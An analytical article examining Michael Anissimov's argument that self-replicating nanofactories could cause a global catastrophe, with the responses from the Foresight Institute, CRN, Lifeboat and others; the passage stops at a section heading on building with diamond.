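# Michael Anissimov on nanotechnology and other existential risks

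## Anissimov, molecular manufacturing and the organisations around him

Michael Anissimov is a futurist writer who argued in the 2000s that molecular manufacturing, a technology nobody had yet built, could destroy civilisation. It would use machines that place molecules or atoms precisely to make large products. Anissimov made his case mainly on his own website, Accelerating Future. He also worked for two small non-profit organisations concerned with human extinction, as a fundraiser for the Lifeboat Foundation and as media director at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

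The website existed by June 2004, when Anissimov (2004) referred readers to a graph on it in *More Dangers from Molecular Nanotechnology*. It is less clear when the blog began. In June 2008, Wood (2008), in *Accelerating Future*, recommended it for its well-written articles and picked out a step-by-step reply to Richard Jones's sceptical assessment of molecular manufacturing. An undated promotional biography from World Transformed puts the readership at more than 100,000 visitors a month. It also gives Anissimov's age as 21 in 2005, so he would have been about 20 when he wrote the list of dangers.

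An October 2006 version of Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation* lists Anissimov as the foundation's fundraising director. He and Mijic wrote a series for the magazine GOOD on the singularity, the idea that smarter-than-human intelligence would transform the world very quickly. An author's note there describes Anissimov as the Singularity Institute's media director and a co-organiser of its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The series began on Monday 16 November, which matches the 2009 calendar. *Michael Anissimov*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong by Anissimov, Grognor and PeerInfinity, dates his work on the Summit to 2009–2012 and uses the institute's later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

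Much of Anissimov's blog is now hard to access, so the most reliable sources for his views are the pieces he signed elsewhere. Lifeboat's blog carried unsigned posts on his favourite subjects. He may have written some of them, but a shared subject is weak evidence of authorship, so the posts can be attributed only to Lifeboat.

### Molecular manufacturing

Accounts of the idea usually start with an after-dinner talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959. He said that the principles of physics "do not speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom", a sentence Anissimov quoted in GOOD. Feynman was describing what physics permits, and Keiper (2003) pointed out in *The Nanotechnology Revolution* that he had no clear conception of how anyone would make or use such tiny machines. The talk drew little attention at the time.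 The scanning tunnelling microscope did not arrive until 1981, and by the end of that decade physicists at IBM had used one to spell out their company's name in 35 xenon atoms.

Eric Drexler proposed manufacturing at the molecular scale, which goes far beyond moving 35 atoms on a surface. He began working out the idea in the mid-1970s as an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, before he had heard of Feynman's lecture. He started from biology. Living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosomes that build every protein in the body, and Drexler thought engineers could adapt similar machinery to make nonliving products.

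In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler called the central device an assembler. It would be a programmable molecular machine, able to place atoms "in almost any reasonable arrangement" and to build a copy of itself. Copying is essential because a single assembler handles only a few atoms at a time and would take far too long to make an object large enough to pick up. Its first job is therefore to make more assemblers. If their number doubles each round, there are about a trillion after forty rounds. In Drexler's example, replicating assemblers build a rocket engine in a vat of fuel and raw materials. A "seed" holds the plans, and the engine is finished in less than a day with almost no human attention.

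Later designs replaced the vat with a nanofactory, which its proponents imagine as a machine, perhaps small enough for a desk, with the molecular machinery inside it. It would turn feedstock into finished products, which could include another nanofactory. The Foresight Institute's *replicating nanofactories redux*, a blog post replying to Anissimov, gives two reasons for the change. Free-floating assemblers were nowhere near the best way to organise production, and they were the source of the fear of "grey goo", self-replicating nanomachines that spread out of control and consume their surroundings. According to the post, a nanofactory would remove even the conceptual possibility of that accident.

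*First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry*, an undated essay by Anissimov on Lifeboat's website, describes nanofactory technology as starting with an assembler of perhaps a couple of million atoms, basically an artificial ribosome. This would lead to a desktop machine in which many trillions of tiny arms put together products of ordinary size. Anissimov expected the machine to be productive because very small arms can move very fast. The basic chemical step in the diamond-building versions is mechanosynthesis, which means making a bond by mechanically holding a reactive molecule in the right place. Since the early machines would probably build with carbon, most of their products would be diamond, including plates and coffee makers.

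For the readers of GOOD he used a friendlier name, the "everything machine", though the machine he described could not make everything. He expected the earliest nanofactories to handle only a couple of types of atom, say carbon and hydrogen, and to use purified natural gas as feedstock and sunlight as power. Within those limits, he thought they could build almost any chemically stable structure. Drexler was more cautious. Interviewed for GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (another name for molecular manufacturing, as is "molecular nanotechnology", or MNT), he said that the idea "does not include the concept of a 'universal assembler'" able to make any possible object. He also called building things literally atom by atom an inaccurate popularisation.

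None of this machinery existed when Anissimov was writing. Keiper observed in 2003 that many designs for molecular machines existed but nobody knew how to make the assembler itself. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later reviewed the subject and found little consensus about whether the technology is feasible or how anyone would develop it.

Meanwhile the word "nanotechnology" had come to mean a kind of materials science, an offshoot of ordinary chemical engineering. Some materials gain useful properties when manufacturers grind them into particles a few billionths of a metre across, and by 2003 companies were putting such particles into sunscreens, paints, stain-repellent clothing and tennis equipment. This work involves no machines that position molecules and nothing that copies itself. Drexler complained to Wired News that if research on waterproof fabric coatings counted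 as nanotechnology, "then the term has become almost meaningless".

The shared name also led people to assume that the products of molecular manufacturing would be tiny, like sunscreen particles. One of those unsigned Lifeboat posts, *The Bulletin of Atomic Scientists Displays Gaps in Nanotechnology Understanding* (2007), criticised the *Bulletin* for warning of highly destructive missiles the size of an insect. Such missiles are impossible because chemical bonds can pack only so much energy into a small space. The post argued that the danger lay in the size, performance and quantity of what nanofactories could produce. It noted that ribosomes, which are molecular machines, have built organisms weighing thousands of tons.

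Anissimov knew the difference between the two fields, but he did not always keep them separate. In the Lifeboat essay he argued that nobody could hold the technology back once international research had started and investors were pouring in money, "which has already happened for nano". The United States government's National Nanotechnology Initiative did start with a budget of $422 million, and businesses were spending billions. But according to Keiper, the business spending went to mainstream nanotechnology, and the federal programme had overlooked the assembler. Heavy investment in coatings and powders is weak evidence that a nanofactory is coming, or that nobody could stop one.

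### Existential risk

Anissimov and Lifeboat took most of their vocabulary for discussing the danger from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity can be endurable, where the victims recover or find ways to cope, or terminal, where they die or permanently lose the life they could have had. A stolen car, for example, is a personal and endurable misfortune, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

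The definition covers more than extinction, since a permanent tyranny or permanent stagnation could qualify even if everyone survived. It excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, so Bostrom counted a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, as global but endurable. The broader term "global catastrophic risk" covers harm on that scale whether or not humanity could recover. An argument that nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe therefore does not establish that it poses an existential risk.

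Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the best estimate available at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but Bostrom still classed the test as an existential risk because nobody at the time knew enough to rule that out. This definition suits subjects like molecular manufacturing, where nobody knows whether the machine can exist. It also means that a risk on the list in 2002 can later be removed without anyone having made a mistake.

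Bostrom listed ways the world might end suddenly, in rough order of probability, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and accidental grey goo sixth. He offered the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim.

### Foresight, CRN and Lifeboat

Drexler and Christine Peterson co-founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* appeared. Its purpose was to help society prepare for advanced technologies, especially nanotechnology. It was the oldest of the three organisations in Anissimov's part of the field and the most favourable to development. Its officers disagreed with Anissimov because they thought a responsible mainstream should build the technology promptly.

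The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) was younger and much smaller. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded it in December 2002. Phoenix, who had studied computer science at Stanford, handled the technical side and became director of research. His best-known paper presents a design for a primitive nanofactory. Treder had a background in business management and served as president, later as executive director. In its founding announcement, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (2003) looked forward to a world that uses nanotechnology widely for productive purposes, with "effective administration" to limit malicious uses.

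CRN set out to educate the people who would influence the technology or be affected by it, and built no hardware. Treder (2004), in *Accurately Describing a Technology That Does Not Yet Exist*, described the subject of that education as "exponential general-purpose molecular manufacturing", which excludes nanotechnology products such as sunscreen. The founders' definition of "responsible" became more specific over time. Treder (2006), in *Irresponsible Nanotechnology*, listed five conditions: preventing an arms race, preventing a monopoly, sharing the benefits widely, regulating environmental effects worldwide, and guarding against economic disruption and the suffering it would bring. The list does not name extinction, though Bostrom thought an arms race might lead to it.

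The Lifeboat Foundation's central concern was human extinction. Its founder, Eric Klien, was a web-hosting entrepreneur who had tried in the 1990s to start a floating libertarian city in the Caribbean. The foundation's *Looking Human Extinction in the Face* quotes an interview in which Lifeboat spokesman Philippe van Nedervelde recalled that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had "shaken wide awake" Klien, who already knew something about nanotechnology. Klien concluded that smaller and smaller groups would be able to do more and more damage, and he founded Lifeboat in 2002. According to his biography on the foundation's *Advisory Board*, he sold his company in October 2005 to work on Lifeboat full time.

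The Lifeboat Foundation planned "shields" to stop a threat and "preservers" to keep some people alive if the shields failed. The shields in its *FAQ* include BioShield, a $100 billion programme to speed up defences against viruses, and NanoShield, a kind of immune system against hostile nanomachines. The preservers were self-sustaining space colonies and sealed bunkers on Earth. The foundation reasoned that people can seldom slow a dangerous technology, so defenders should try to get ahead of it.

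These were very large ambitions for an organisation of its size. The October 2006 Wikipedia text lists four officers: Klien, van Nedervelde, Anissimov, and Michael Vassar, who was director of long-term strategy. The organisation also had a scientific advisory board of 221 people, including three Nobel laureates. A famous name on such a large board doesn't show how much work that person did, but Anissimov's place among the four officers suggests he had a more active role.

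### His connection with CRN

Anissimov's writing shows his link to CRN most clearly. He described his June 2004 list of dangers as an "add-on" to the list on CRN's website, and told readers to read CRN's page first. He also complained that the website largely ignored superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond any human's. He took the requirements for true grey goo from Phoenix's *Thirty Essential Nanotechnology Studies*. In the Lifeboat essay he used Phoenix's design again, this time for the size, output and copying time of the nanofactory in his own calculation. He was therefore working from CRN's technical assumptions, and any error in Phoenix's figures would carry over into his.

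In August 2005, CRN set up a task force to study the social effects of molecular manufacturing and recommend policy. IEET's *Treder Forms Task Force to Study Societal Implications of Nanotech* (2005) names Bostrom, the science-fiction author David Brin, Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. ScienceBlog's fuller announcement, *Kurzweil, Others Form Task Force on Nano's Societal Implications*, lists the same four as charter members. Anissimov is not among them, so these lists don't show that he had a formal role.

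The task force grew, and some of its new members came from Anissimov's circle. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* lists Vassar, his fellow officer at Lifeboat, as a member, and credits Vassar with writing the NanoShield proposal with the nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas. The futurist Brian Wang was also a member, and his biography on the same page describes him as moderator of the technology sub-group. No membership list or biography confirms that Anissimov joined, though it would be no surprise if he had. The author's note in GOOD and the World Transformed biography both set out his credentials without mentioning CRN. The World Transformed biography does mention consulting work for more than a dozen transhumanist organisations and companies, but doesn't name them. The evidence suggests that he read CRN's work closely and added to it from outside.

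## Anissimov's case that nanofactories could be catastrophic

Anissimov argues that because a nanofactory could build more nanofactories, a country could go from one machine to hundreds of millions within weeks. Those machines could make weapons as easily as plates, for little more than the price of the carbon, and the first state to own them could overwhelm any other. He concludes that someone has to decide which designs nanofactories may build, and that the rules have to apply everywhere. He set out most of this in his undated Lifeboat essay, where he called nanofactories "the most dangerous technology that mankind has ever faced".

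### From one factory to 200 million

The essay's example begins with a single 10 kg nanofactory finished on 1 January 2020, though none existed by that date. It can make 4 kg of diamond-like material in three hours and a copy of itself in fifteen, so the number of factories doubles every fifteen hours. The twenty-eighth doubling takes the total from 134 million to 268 million, passing 200 million, and ends after 17.5 days, which Anissimov rounded to 18. He allowed another week for delivery and concluded that most homes in the country could have a nanofactory within a month. By comparison, he estimated that the internet took about 15 years to reach half of American households.

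Each factory would produce 32 kg a day, or nearly 12 tonnes a year, so two hundred million would produce about 2.3 billion tonnes a year. His arithmetic is correct, but it describes growth without shortages or breakdowns.

The performance figures came from Phoenix's (2003) *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*. Phoenix assumed that the hardest part already existed, a working fabricator, which is the microscopic device that does the chemistry. He then asked how to combine vast numbers of fabricators into a factory. He called his three-hour production cycle "plausible, though not defensible". He based it on an assembler design by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, which needed 28 hours to put together a billion atoms, and assumed that a different control system would make it about ten times faster. The copying time is also uncertain. Anissimov quotes fifteen hours, but Freitas and Merkle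 (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, give twelve for the same factory.

Errors of this kind weaken the example only slightly. With twelve-hour copying, the 28 doublings take two weeks. If Phoenix's tenfold speed-up failed completely, they would take about six months, which is still very fast for re-equipping a whole country.

Power is a bigger problem. Phoenix estimated that one factory at full speed might give off about 200 kilowatts of heat. At that rate, 200 million factories would draw 40 terawatts, roughly twice what the world now uses from all sources. Building them would also take a lot of power. By Phoenix's figures, a large power station of one gigawatt could supply the energy to make about 12,000 factories a day. In Anissimov's example, the number of factories grows from 100 million to 200 million in the last fifteen hours, which would take about 13,000 such stations.

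Phoenix's partial answer was that nanofactories could make lightweight solar collectors, which he thought would generate as much energy as their manufacture used within a few days. Four square miles of collector would replace one power station, but replacing 13,000 stations would take some 52,000 square miles, about the area of Greece. Finding and covering that much land would make the explosion take longer than eighteen days. Phoenix himself estimated that factories for the world's population could be ready in "a few months" if the feedstock was easy to produce.

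Phoenix said that no one could estimate the price of a nanofactory's feedstock before a fabricator design existed. He noted that ultrapure complex chemicals can cost thousands of dollars a gram, but expected nanofactories to need simpler ones. The 200 million factories would weigh two million tonnes, so even at one dollar a gram their feedstock would cost two trillion dollars.

The example also requires that copies of copies keep working. Background radiation would spoil around ten billion microscopic blocks in every production cycle, so Phoenix added spare fabricators and an extra cycle to compensate. Getting from the first fabricator to the first tabletop factory would take about 60 intermediate machines, each roughly twice the size of the last. Phoenix estimated that this would take at least 40 days, even if every design worked the first time. Anissimov's timeline starts only once that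 factory exists. A blogger writing as selenite0 thought that Phoenix's basic design could work, but that it would need a lot of supporting infrastructure and could not copy itself anywhere near as fast as advertised.

Anissimov acknowledged part of this. He wrote that early nanofactories would probably need a lot of power and feedstock, so the explosion "would be rather delayed". His example describes a later model that is efficient and tolerates impure feedstock, because he thought nobody would mass-produce any other kind. He also mentioned a scenario of Vassar's in which the owners keep prices artificially high and adoption takes months or years. He was less careful in a blog passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *The first nanofactories*. There he listed the first machines' likely faults, including chemical inflexibility and heavy electricity use, but predicted that the first model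 might be among the most widely distributed. Without serious restrictions on copying, he expected "a near-exponential flood of nanofactories and nanoproducts". These views are hard to reconcile. If the first model needs too much power and feedstock to spread, governments get some warning before nanofactories become widespread.

### Cheap weapons and the first state to have them

Weapons cost a lot today largely because skilled people have to make them. Anissimov expected nanofactories to remove nearly all of that labour, leaving only the raw material and the design. He thought the owner of an unrestricted nanofactory could spend a few million dollars on programming and engineering and, after a couple of months of production, have new weapons in almost any quantity. His list includes guns, armour, drones, combat aircraft, beam weapons and missiles. It also includes equipment for enriching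 uranium, so nanofactories could spread nuclear weapons too.

Anissimov was careless about what diamond can do. He suggested that a car made of "nanodiamond" might weigh around a hundredth of an ounce without its fuel. Spread over the outside of a large car, that much carbon would form a film only about ten atoms thick. But his central economic claim doesn't depend on such claims about diamond. Open Philanthropy was far less confident that anyone could build the technology, but agreed that it would probably make new weapons easier to develop and let people produce them quickly and cheaply from an extremely small manufacturing base.

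Anissimov quoted a passage from Ed Regis's book *Nano* that describes Drexler's reasoning. The first nation to develop the technology would become the dominant power, "the Leading Force", with weapons against which nobody else had a defence. Its lead would be hard to close because it would grow with every doubling. In Anissimov's example, a rival two weeks behind would have one factory when the leader had millions. He concluded that a single rogue nation could reduce the capital of any opponent, however large, to "smoking craters".

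Such a lead may never exist, since several countries could reach the goal at about the same time. But Mark Gubrud, whose paper on the subject is in the archives of the Foresight Institute, thought a confrontation between rough equals would be unstable, and he considered it a common fallacy to assume that one side would have all the advantage. Nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but with self-copying factories, each side would feel pressure to begin its build-up before the other did. Once large forces stood close together at sea and in space, the side that struck first would have an advantage. Gubrud's point strengthens Anissimov's argument, which then no longer depends on one side getting far ahead.

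### The reply to the *Bulletin*

On 18 February 2007 the Lifeboat Foundation posted its reply to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which had warned of insect-sized missiles when it moved its Doomsday Clock to five minutes to midnight. The foundation correctly objected that chemical bonds cannot store enough energy for such a missile. But this objection does not apply to the *Bulletin*'s other example, microscopic delivery systems for pathogens, because the harm they do does not depend on stored energy.

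Anissimov may have written the reply. It recommends the nanotechnology pages of Accelerating Future as further reading, and he was posting on the blog at the time. The writer of an entry from that January mentions "Michael Anissimov (a.k.a. me)" (Lifeboat Foundation, 2007). But other people also wrote for the blog, and the Lifeboat Foundation's record of the February post identifies its author only by an account number.

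Two of the post's calculations of how quickly nanofactories could multiply are wrong. The post says that a 100 kg factory doubling every twelve hours would produce 819,200 kg of factory in a week. A week allows fourteen doublings, which give 1,638,400 kg. The writer seems to have stopped at thirteen. The post also says that going from one molecular manipulator to "many trillions" takes about 33 doublings, but 33 doublings give only 8.6 billion, and even one trillion takes 40. Phoenix's factory contains more than 10¹⁷ fabricators, which would take about 57 doublings.

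The first slip understates the writer's own case by half. The second matters a little more, because the post uses the 33 doublings to argue that nobody would have managed to develop a nanofactory unless it could produce its own weight within about twelve hours. This doesn't follow, because at one doubling a week, 57 doublings take just over a year, and plenty of engineering projects last longer than that. A slow nanofactory is quite possible, and it would give everyone else much more time to react.

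### Goo, heat and the rest of the 2004 list

Anissimov thought the technology could go wrong in other ways besides war. His June 2004 list includes the mass production of human beings in artificial wombs and the ruin of religions by technological miracles, and it ends with artificial intelligence built on cheap nanocomputers. He played down several of the entries.

The original fear was of grey goo on Earth. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler imagines tough artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". By 2004 Drexler was more worried about deliberate abuse, and Anissimov thought accidental grey goo on Earth seemed unlikely. A single small machine would have to move, protect itself with a shell, control its own actions, process raw material for energy and parts, and build copies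 of itself.

He thought an accident was easier to imagine in space. Machines designed to mine asteroids would already have most of these abilities. They would have sunlight for power and carbon-rich asteroids for feedstock. They would not have to overcome gravity or air resistance, although cosmic rays would make the shell harder to design. Still, he thought such machines would be too stupid to threaten human life. They might consume valuable mineral deposits, leave junk in orbit and damage unprotected structures.

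"Green goo" was Anissimov's name for living things that nanomachines have enhanced until they run out of control. He began with the respirocyte, an artificial red blood cell that Freitas had designed to carry oxygen far more efficiently than a natural one. If people put similar machines into microbes, plants or animals, and the machines copied themselves and passed from parent to offspring, the organism might outgrow everything around it. He saw little reason to build grey goo from scratch when most of what is needed already exists in nature. He still rated green goo below many of the other dangers. He also called volcanic damage from deep mining possibly "low-probability in the near term".

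He took the heat limit more seriously. All working machines give off heat, and he quoted a calculation by Robert Bradbury that the Earth can tolerate about 10¹⁵ watts of it, a little under one per cent of the sunlight the planet absorbs. Divided among ten billion people, that is 100,000 watts each. If a nanorobot uses ten trillionths of a watt, 10¹⁶ of them would use up one person's share and weigh only about 10 kg. The limit for the whole world is therefore about 100 billion kg of continuously running nanorobots. Anissimov thought humanity could easily cross it "unless there are global restrictions on the creation of nanomachinery".

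The heat limit also applies to his later example. At 200 kilowatts each, five billion of Phoenix's factories would reach 10¹⁵ watts by themselves, and with a doubling every fifteen hours, their number would grow from 200 million to five billion in about three days. This could happen without any single owner acting recklessly, which makes the heat limit a better argument for worldwide rules than most of the list. However, the limit depends on how efficient the machines turn out to be, and everyone would be able to see the overheating build up.

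### A central authority for designs

In the Lifeboat essay, Anissimov proposed that a central authority should authenticate every product design before a nanofactory could build it. The authority would have to judge which designs were safe, keep the factories extremely secure, and enforce the law against people who tried to get round it. He told the "open source" generation that freely available weapon designs would be intolerable once anyone could manufacture them. He added that "the libertarian dream of minimalist government, unfortunately, must be discarded".

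Anissimov wanted control at the level of designs because nanofactories can copy themselves. Inspectors can't watch 200 million household machines the way they can count missile plants, so the limits have to be inside the machines from the first generation. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* points out that a product that can itself do general molecular manufacturing is in effect an unregulated nanofactory, "horrifyingly dangerous in the wrong hands". One such product would be enough to start an unrestricted line of copies. The rules would also have to be global, since a country outside the system could supply unrestricted nanofactories to everyone else.

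In an unsigned reply to the *Bulletin*, Lifeboat proposed milder regulation. It compared nanofactories to industrial machinery that needs permits and inspections, and thought existing regulators would be enough in some cases. That approach might suit a few large plants with known owners, but it would not suit the household machines in Anissimov's example.

His essay leaves open who would run the authority, how it would tell a dangerous design from a harmless one, and what would stop it from abusing its power. CRN had wanted a "single, trustworthy, international administration", and Treder asked in IEET's *Nanotechnology and the Potential for Global Governance* whether anyone was closer to being able to create one. He was cautiously optimistic, partly because policy advisers had begun to worry about the risks and bad publicity of early nanoscale technologies. But agreeing to test those technologies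 is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to let one body approve the world's manufacturing.

### One chance in a hundred

Anissimov argued that such drastic measures were justified even if the danger was small. Even a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction, he wrote, would put at risk the entire human future, which might hold "trillions and trillions" of worthwhile lives. With just one trillion future people, the expected loss is ten billion lives, more than everyone alive today. Lifeboat was founded on the same idea. The 2006 text of Wikipedia says that the foundation regarded reducing the risk of extinction as the most useful activity on the planet, and quotes Bostrom's advice to utilitarians: "Minimize existential risk!"

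Anissimov's one-in-a-hundred figure is a problem because he offered it as an illustration and did not derive it. To estimate it, he would have needed the chance that the technology is possible, that someone builds it before defences exist, that a war follows, and that the war kills everyone. The last step is the weakest in the essay, because a rogue state that destroys its enemies' capitals has caused a global catastrophe but has itself survived. Its victory could count as existential in Bostrom's sense if its rule became permanent, but a global authority with control over all manufacturing carries some of the same risk. When trillions of future lives are at stake, any small probability can look decisive, including the probability that the remedy goes wrong.

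He used similar reasoning with people who hoped to live much longer. He told them that existential risk was the greatest threat to a long life, because humanity would "eventually defeat" ageing anyway. The argument depends on that assumption, since for somebody who expects to die of old age before the cure arrives, ageing is a greater threat than a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe.

Anissimov acknowledged that restriction would have a "horrible negative effect" on many of the world's poorest people, who lack housing, electricity and clean water. They had the most to gain from machines that make each additional product for almost nothing. His proposal could avoid much of this harm, since an authority that forbids missiles can still approve water pumps and solar panels. The harm to the poor would be greatest if governments held back the nanofactories themselves, but he called holding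 the technology back until people could handle it "ethically prudent".

He then doubted that anyone could do it. Because research was already international and investors were already funding it, he thought the best hope might be a slow public release or deliberately weak early versions. He wondered whether even that was practical once rival companies and governments saw what the machines could do. The same doubt applies to his central authority, since governments that would not delay a nanofactory for the common good have the same reasons to refuse to let an outside body approve their designs. Anissimov expected senior officials to accept control once they understood the danger, but he calculated that they would have about 18 days from the first unrestricted factory.

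## The replies, and what has happened to the technology

Most people who replied to Anissimov accepted that somebody might someday build a nanofactory. They disagreed with him about how fast the machines would spread, who would get them, and what people should do beforehand.

### Rival policies

The Foresight Institute favoured prompt development because it thought someone would build the technology sooner or later, and the best defence was for a responsible mainstream to build it first. It also argued that people would die if a technology that could relieve poverty and disease arrived late. In its view, alarmists gained publicity from spectacular dangers they had barely studied, while the poor and the sick suffered as a result. The institute compared nanotechnology with the printing press, which helped to bring on Europe's religious wars, though few people would now say that the serfs should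 have stayed illiterate.

It could also point to its own work on grey goo, where it concluded that an assembler was about as likely to escape by accident as a car was to start living on tree sap. That is a good argument for studying the machines in detail but a weaker one for hurrying, because a government that builds quickly for safety's sake gives its rivals a reason to hurry too.

CRN expected that kind of race. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix warned of a fast arms race leading to global war, and thought that "some form of international regulation may be required". They also saw a risk in such regulation, since they listed oppressive world government among the dangers.

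Phoenix explained his worry about war in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*. Like Gubrud, he doubted that nuclear-style deterrence would hold, because attackers would gain far more from nanofactories than defenders would and weapons would change too quickly. A country that saw a rival getting close to building nanofactories might destroy the rival's industry first. By then Phoenix had reversed his view of the safest route. He now preferred open, piecemeal work by hobbyists and academics, which would give society time to adjust and make a large national lead less likely. He thought a secret government programme might succeed in as little as ten years without outsiders having any warning.

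The Lifeboat Foundation favoured active defence, and in January 2008 it opened a fund for NanoShield. Its spokesman admitted in *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) that the orbiting lasers would have to wait. The first goal was to fund a $30,000 study by Freitas of whether grey goo could work at ordinary temperatures.

In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, Freitas started from his own simulations of diamond-building chemistry. The reactions looked extremely reliable at about 80 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, but several critical steps could go wrong at room temperature, about 300 kelvin. Each atom has to bond to atoms already in place, so one mistake can ruin the whole part. A desktop nanofactory could do its chemistry in a small refrigerated compartment and check for errors, but a microscopic replicator has no room for that equipment. Heat might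 therefore rule out diamond-based grey goo, but not nanofactories or the weapons they could make. Such a result would help Lifeboat decide what to defend against, but would have little effect on Anissimov's main argument, which was about war.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubted that anyone could choose a useful defence. Lifeboat invited him onto its scientific advisory board in October 2005, and he published his refusal as *Missing the boat* (Aaronson, 2005). He distrusted predictions that sounded like science fiction and thought the risk of grey goo was small. He considered climate change, the loss of forests and fresh water, and nuclear proliferation more pressing. He also argued that when an event is very unlikely, nobody can tell whether a precaution makes it more or less likely. In his example, Lifeboat's proposed space ark might alert hostile aliens whose warships could be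 destroyed only by grey goo, which humanity had already banned for safety.

Behind the joke is a serious objection to large, irreversible precautions, which applies to Anissimov's worldwide authority as well as to space arks. The objection is weaker against Freitas's study, which would have cost little and involved no deployment. Aaronson's letter also does not address the arms race, and he and Anissimov largely agreed on accidental grey goo.

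### How fast the first machines would spread

The longest argument was between Anissimov's blog and Foresight's. It began with his post on self-replication, which the Foresight Institute answered with *Self-replicating nanofactories?* in April 2009. At least three more Foresight posts followed. The main writer on Foresight's side was J. Storrs Hall, whom Futurismic's *How will the earliest nanofactories emerge?* names as Anissimov's opponent on the question of speed. In a Foresight follow-up, the writer refers to *Nanofuture*, Hall's 2005 book, as his own. The April reply is probably Hall's too, since it makes the same case for specialised machinery.

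Hall, writing for the Foresight Institute, disputed Anissimov's prediction of a near-exponential spread and argued that early nanofactories would be "cranky and experimental". They might be made of DNA and protein, diamond in a high vacuum, or tungsten carbide, and each kind would make things only from its own material. Skilled scientists would have to guide a machine through thousands of steps to make each product, and it would probably break down before it could copy itself.

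Owning an early nanofactory would be like owning the ENIAC computer in 1946, when nobody had to worry about internet viruses. Even an advanced nanofactory would be hard to use at first because no one would have designed products for it. Hall expected development to take decades, and he thought software people underestimated the difficulty because computers had improved about ten times as fast as industry overall.

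Anissimov replied, in a passage that Futurismic quotes, that "if nanofactories work at all, they will be very powerful". He argued that a nanofactory would have more moving parts than a modern $100 million factory, far too many for an operator to guide one by one, so its basic operations would have to run automatically before it counted as a nanofactory. The serious difficulties would therefore show up earlier, when engineers were working with single assemblers or small groups of them.

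The disagreement was partly about the word "nanofactory". Anissimov meant a finished, user-friendly desktop machine. Hall conceded that most people used the word that way, but he expected it to spread to cruder devices, beginning with 3D printers that could print nanoscale circuits. Agreeing on a definition would still leave open how long the crude stage will last. If it lasts for decades, governments will have plenty of time to anticipate the finished machine.

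In the follow-up for the Foresight Institute, Hall conceded far more than he needed to. He argued that two small nanofactories should build one factory twice as large, with more specialised production lines, instead of continuing to copy themselves. The larger factory would then build the next one faster. If the first step takes a week and each later step takes half as long as the one before, the total is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 days and so on, which stays below 14 days however many steps there are. Hall called this "Zeno's Factory". In practice, raw materials, the speed of light and, above all, the supply of new designs would limit it.

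Even so, Hall guessed that once somebody had a machine as complex as the one Anissimov described, the world would be "within a month" of replacing its entire infrastructure. That would give a government no more useful time than Anissimov's 18 days to 200 million factories. The two men differed mainly about the years before that month. Hall thought that limited nanofactories would already be as common as laser printers, and that capable artificial intelligence would be helping to design products and stop attacks. Anissimov feared that the finished machine would reach a world with no defences.

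### Who would get one

In the post that started the exchange, Anissimov found it remarkable that Kurzweil, Foresight and CRN all thought humanity could manage "universal self-replicating constructors" without near-certain disaster. The Foresight Institute replied that people had managed such constructors for tens of thousands of years, since living things from elephants to yeast qualify. It added that terrorists skilled enough to misuse molecular manufacturing could already engineer a dangerous flu virus, and had not done so. One could answer, though Anissimov did not, that nobody can program yeast to make a rifle. We also can't infer much from the restraint of today's few experts about what would happen if a machine could do their work for anyone.

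Foresight's economic argument was better. Drexler had pointed out that specialised mills, each repeating one operation, are much more efficient than a universal constructor. The institute estimated that a mill would take milliseconds to do a job that would take a universal machine months. Shops would therefore sell machines that could make almost anything except more molecular manufacturing equipment, so ordinary owners could not start a chain of copies. Some of Foresight's people had already begun to discourage self-replicating designs altogether. One of them recalls in *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* that Kurzweil suspected a political motive and that he thought defenders would still need such machines against hostile replicators.

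If Foresight is right about the mills, much of Anissimov's case for controlling household machines disappears. An illegal universal constructor that took three months to copy itself would need seven years for the 28 doublings in his example. Hall later argued that the owner of a slow universal machine would use it to build a faster one. Anissimov could have used this argument in reply, though there is no sign that he did. But building a faster machine takes designs and skill, so the danger would come more from well-equipped groups than from ordinary customers.

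Foresight also thought existing law would provide much of the control needed. A truly universal constructor would need a separate licence for every regulated substance it could make, so "Sony is not going to be selling these things on the streets of Mumbai". Software in each machine could help the 99.999 per cent of users with legitimate purposes and watch for the rest. Taken literally, that percentage leaves 2,000 dangerous owners among 200 million, and the risk depends on how much harm one of them could do. The proposal resembles Anissimov's in that licences and supervising software both control what a factory may build, though he wanted a single worldwide authority to exercise that control.

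Foresight answered the fear of a nanofactory in every home well, but its answer to the fear of war between states was much less convincing. It concluded that consumer nanofactories were "really a non-problem". It accepted that national laboratories could be a threat, and proposed the safeguards already used in biotechnology, along with additional ones. But licensing would not restrain a government that had its own billion-dollar plant, and efficient mills would only help it to arm faster. Hall expected the existing nuclear powers to lead and to see no reason to upset a world they already dominated, but Phoenix's account of pre-emptive attack gives them one.

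### Trying to build with diamond

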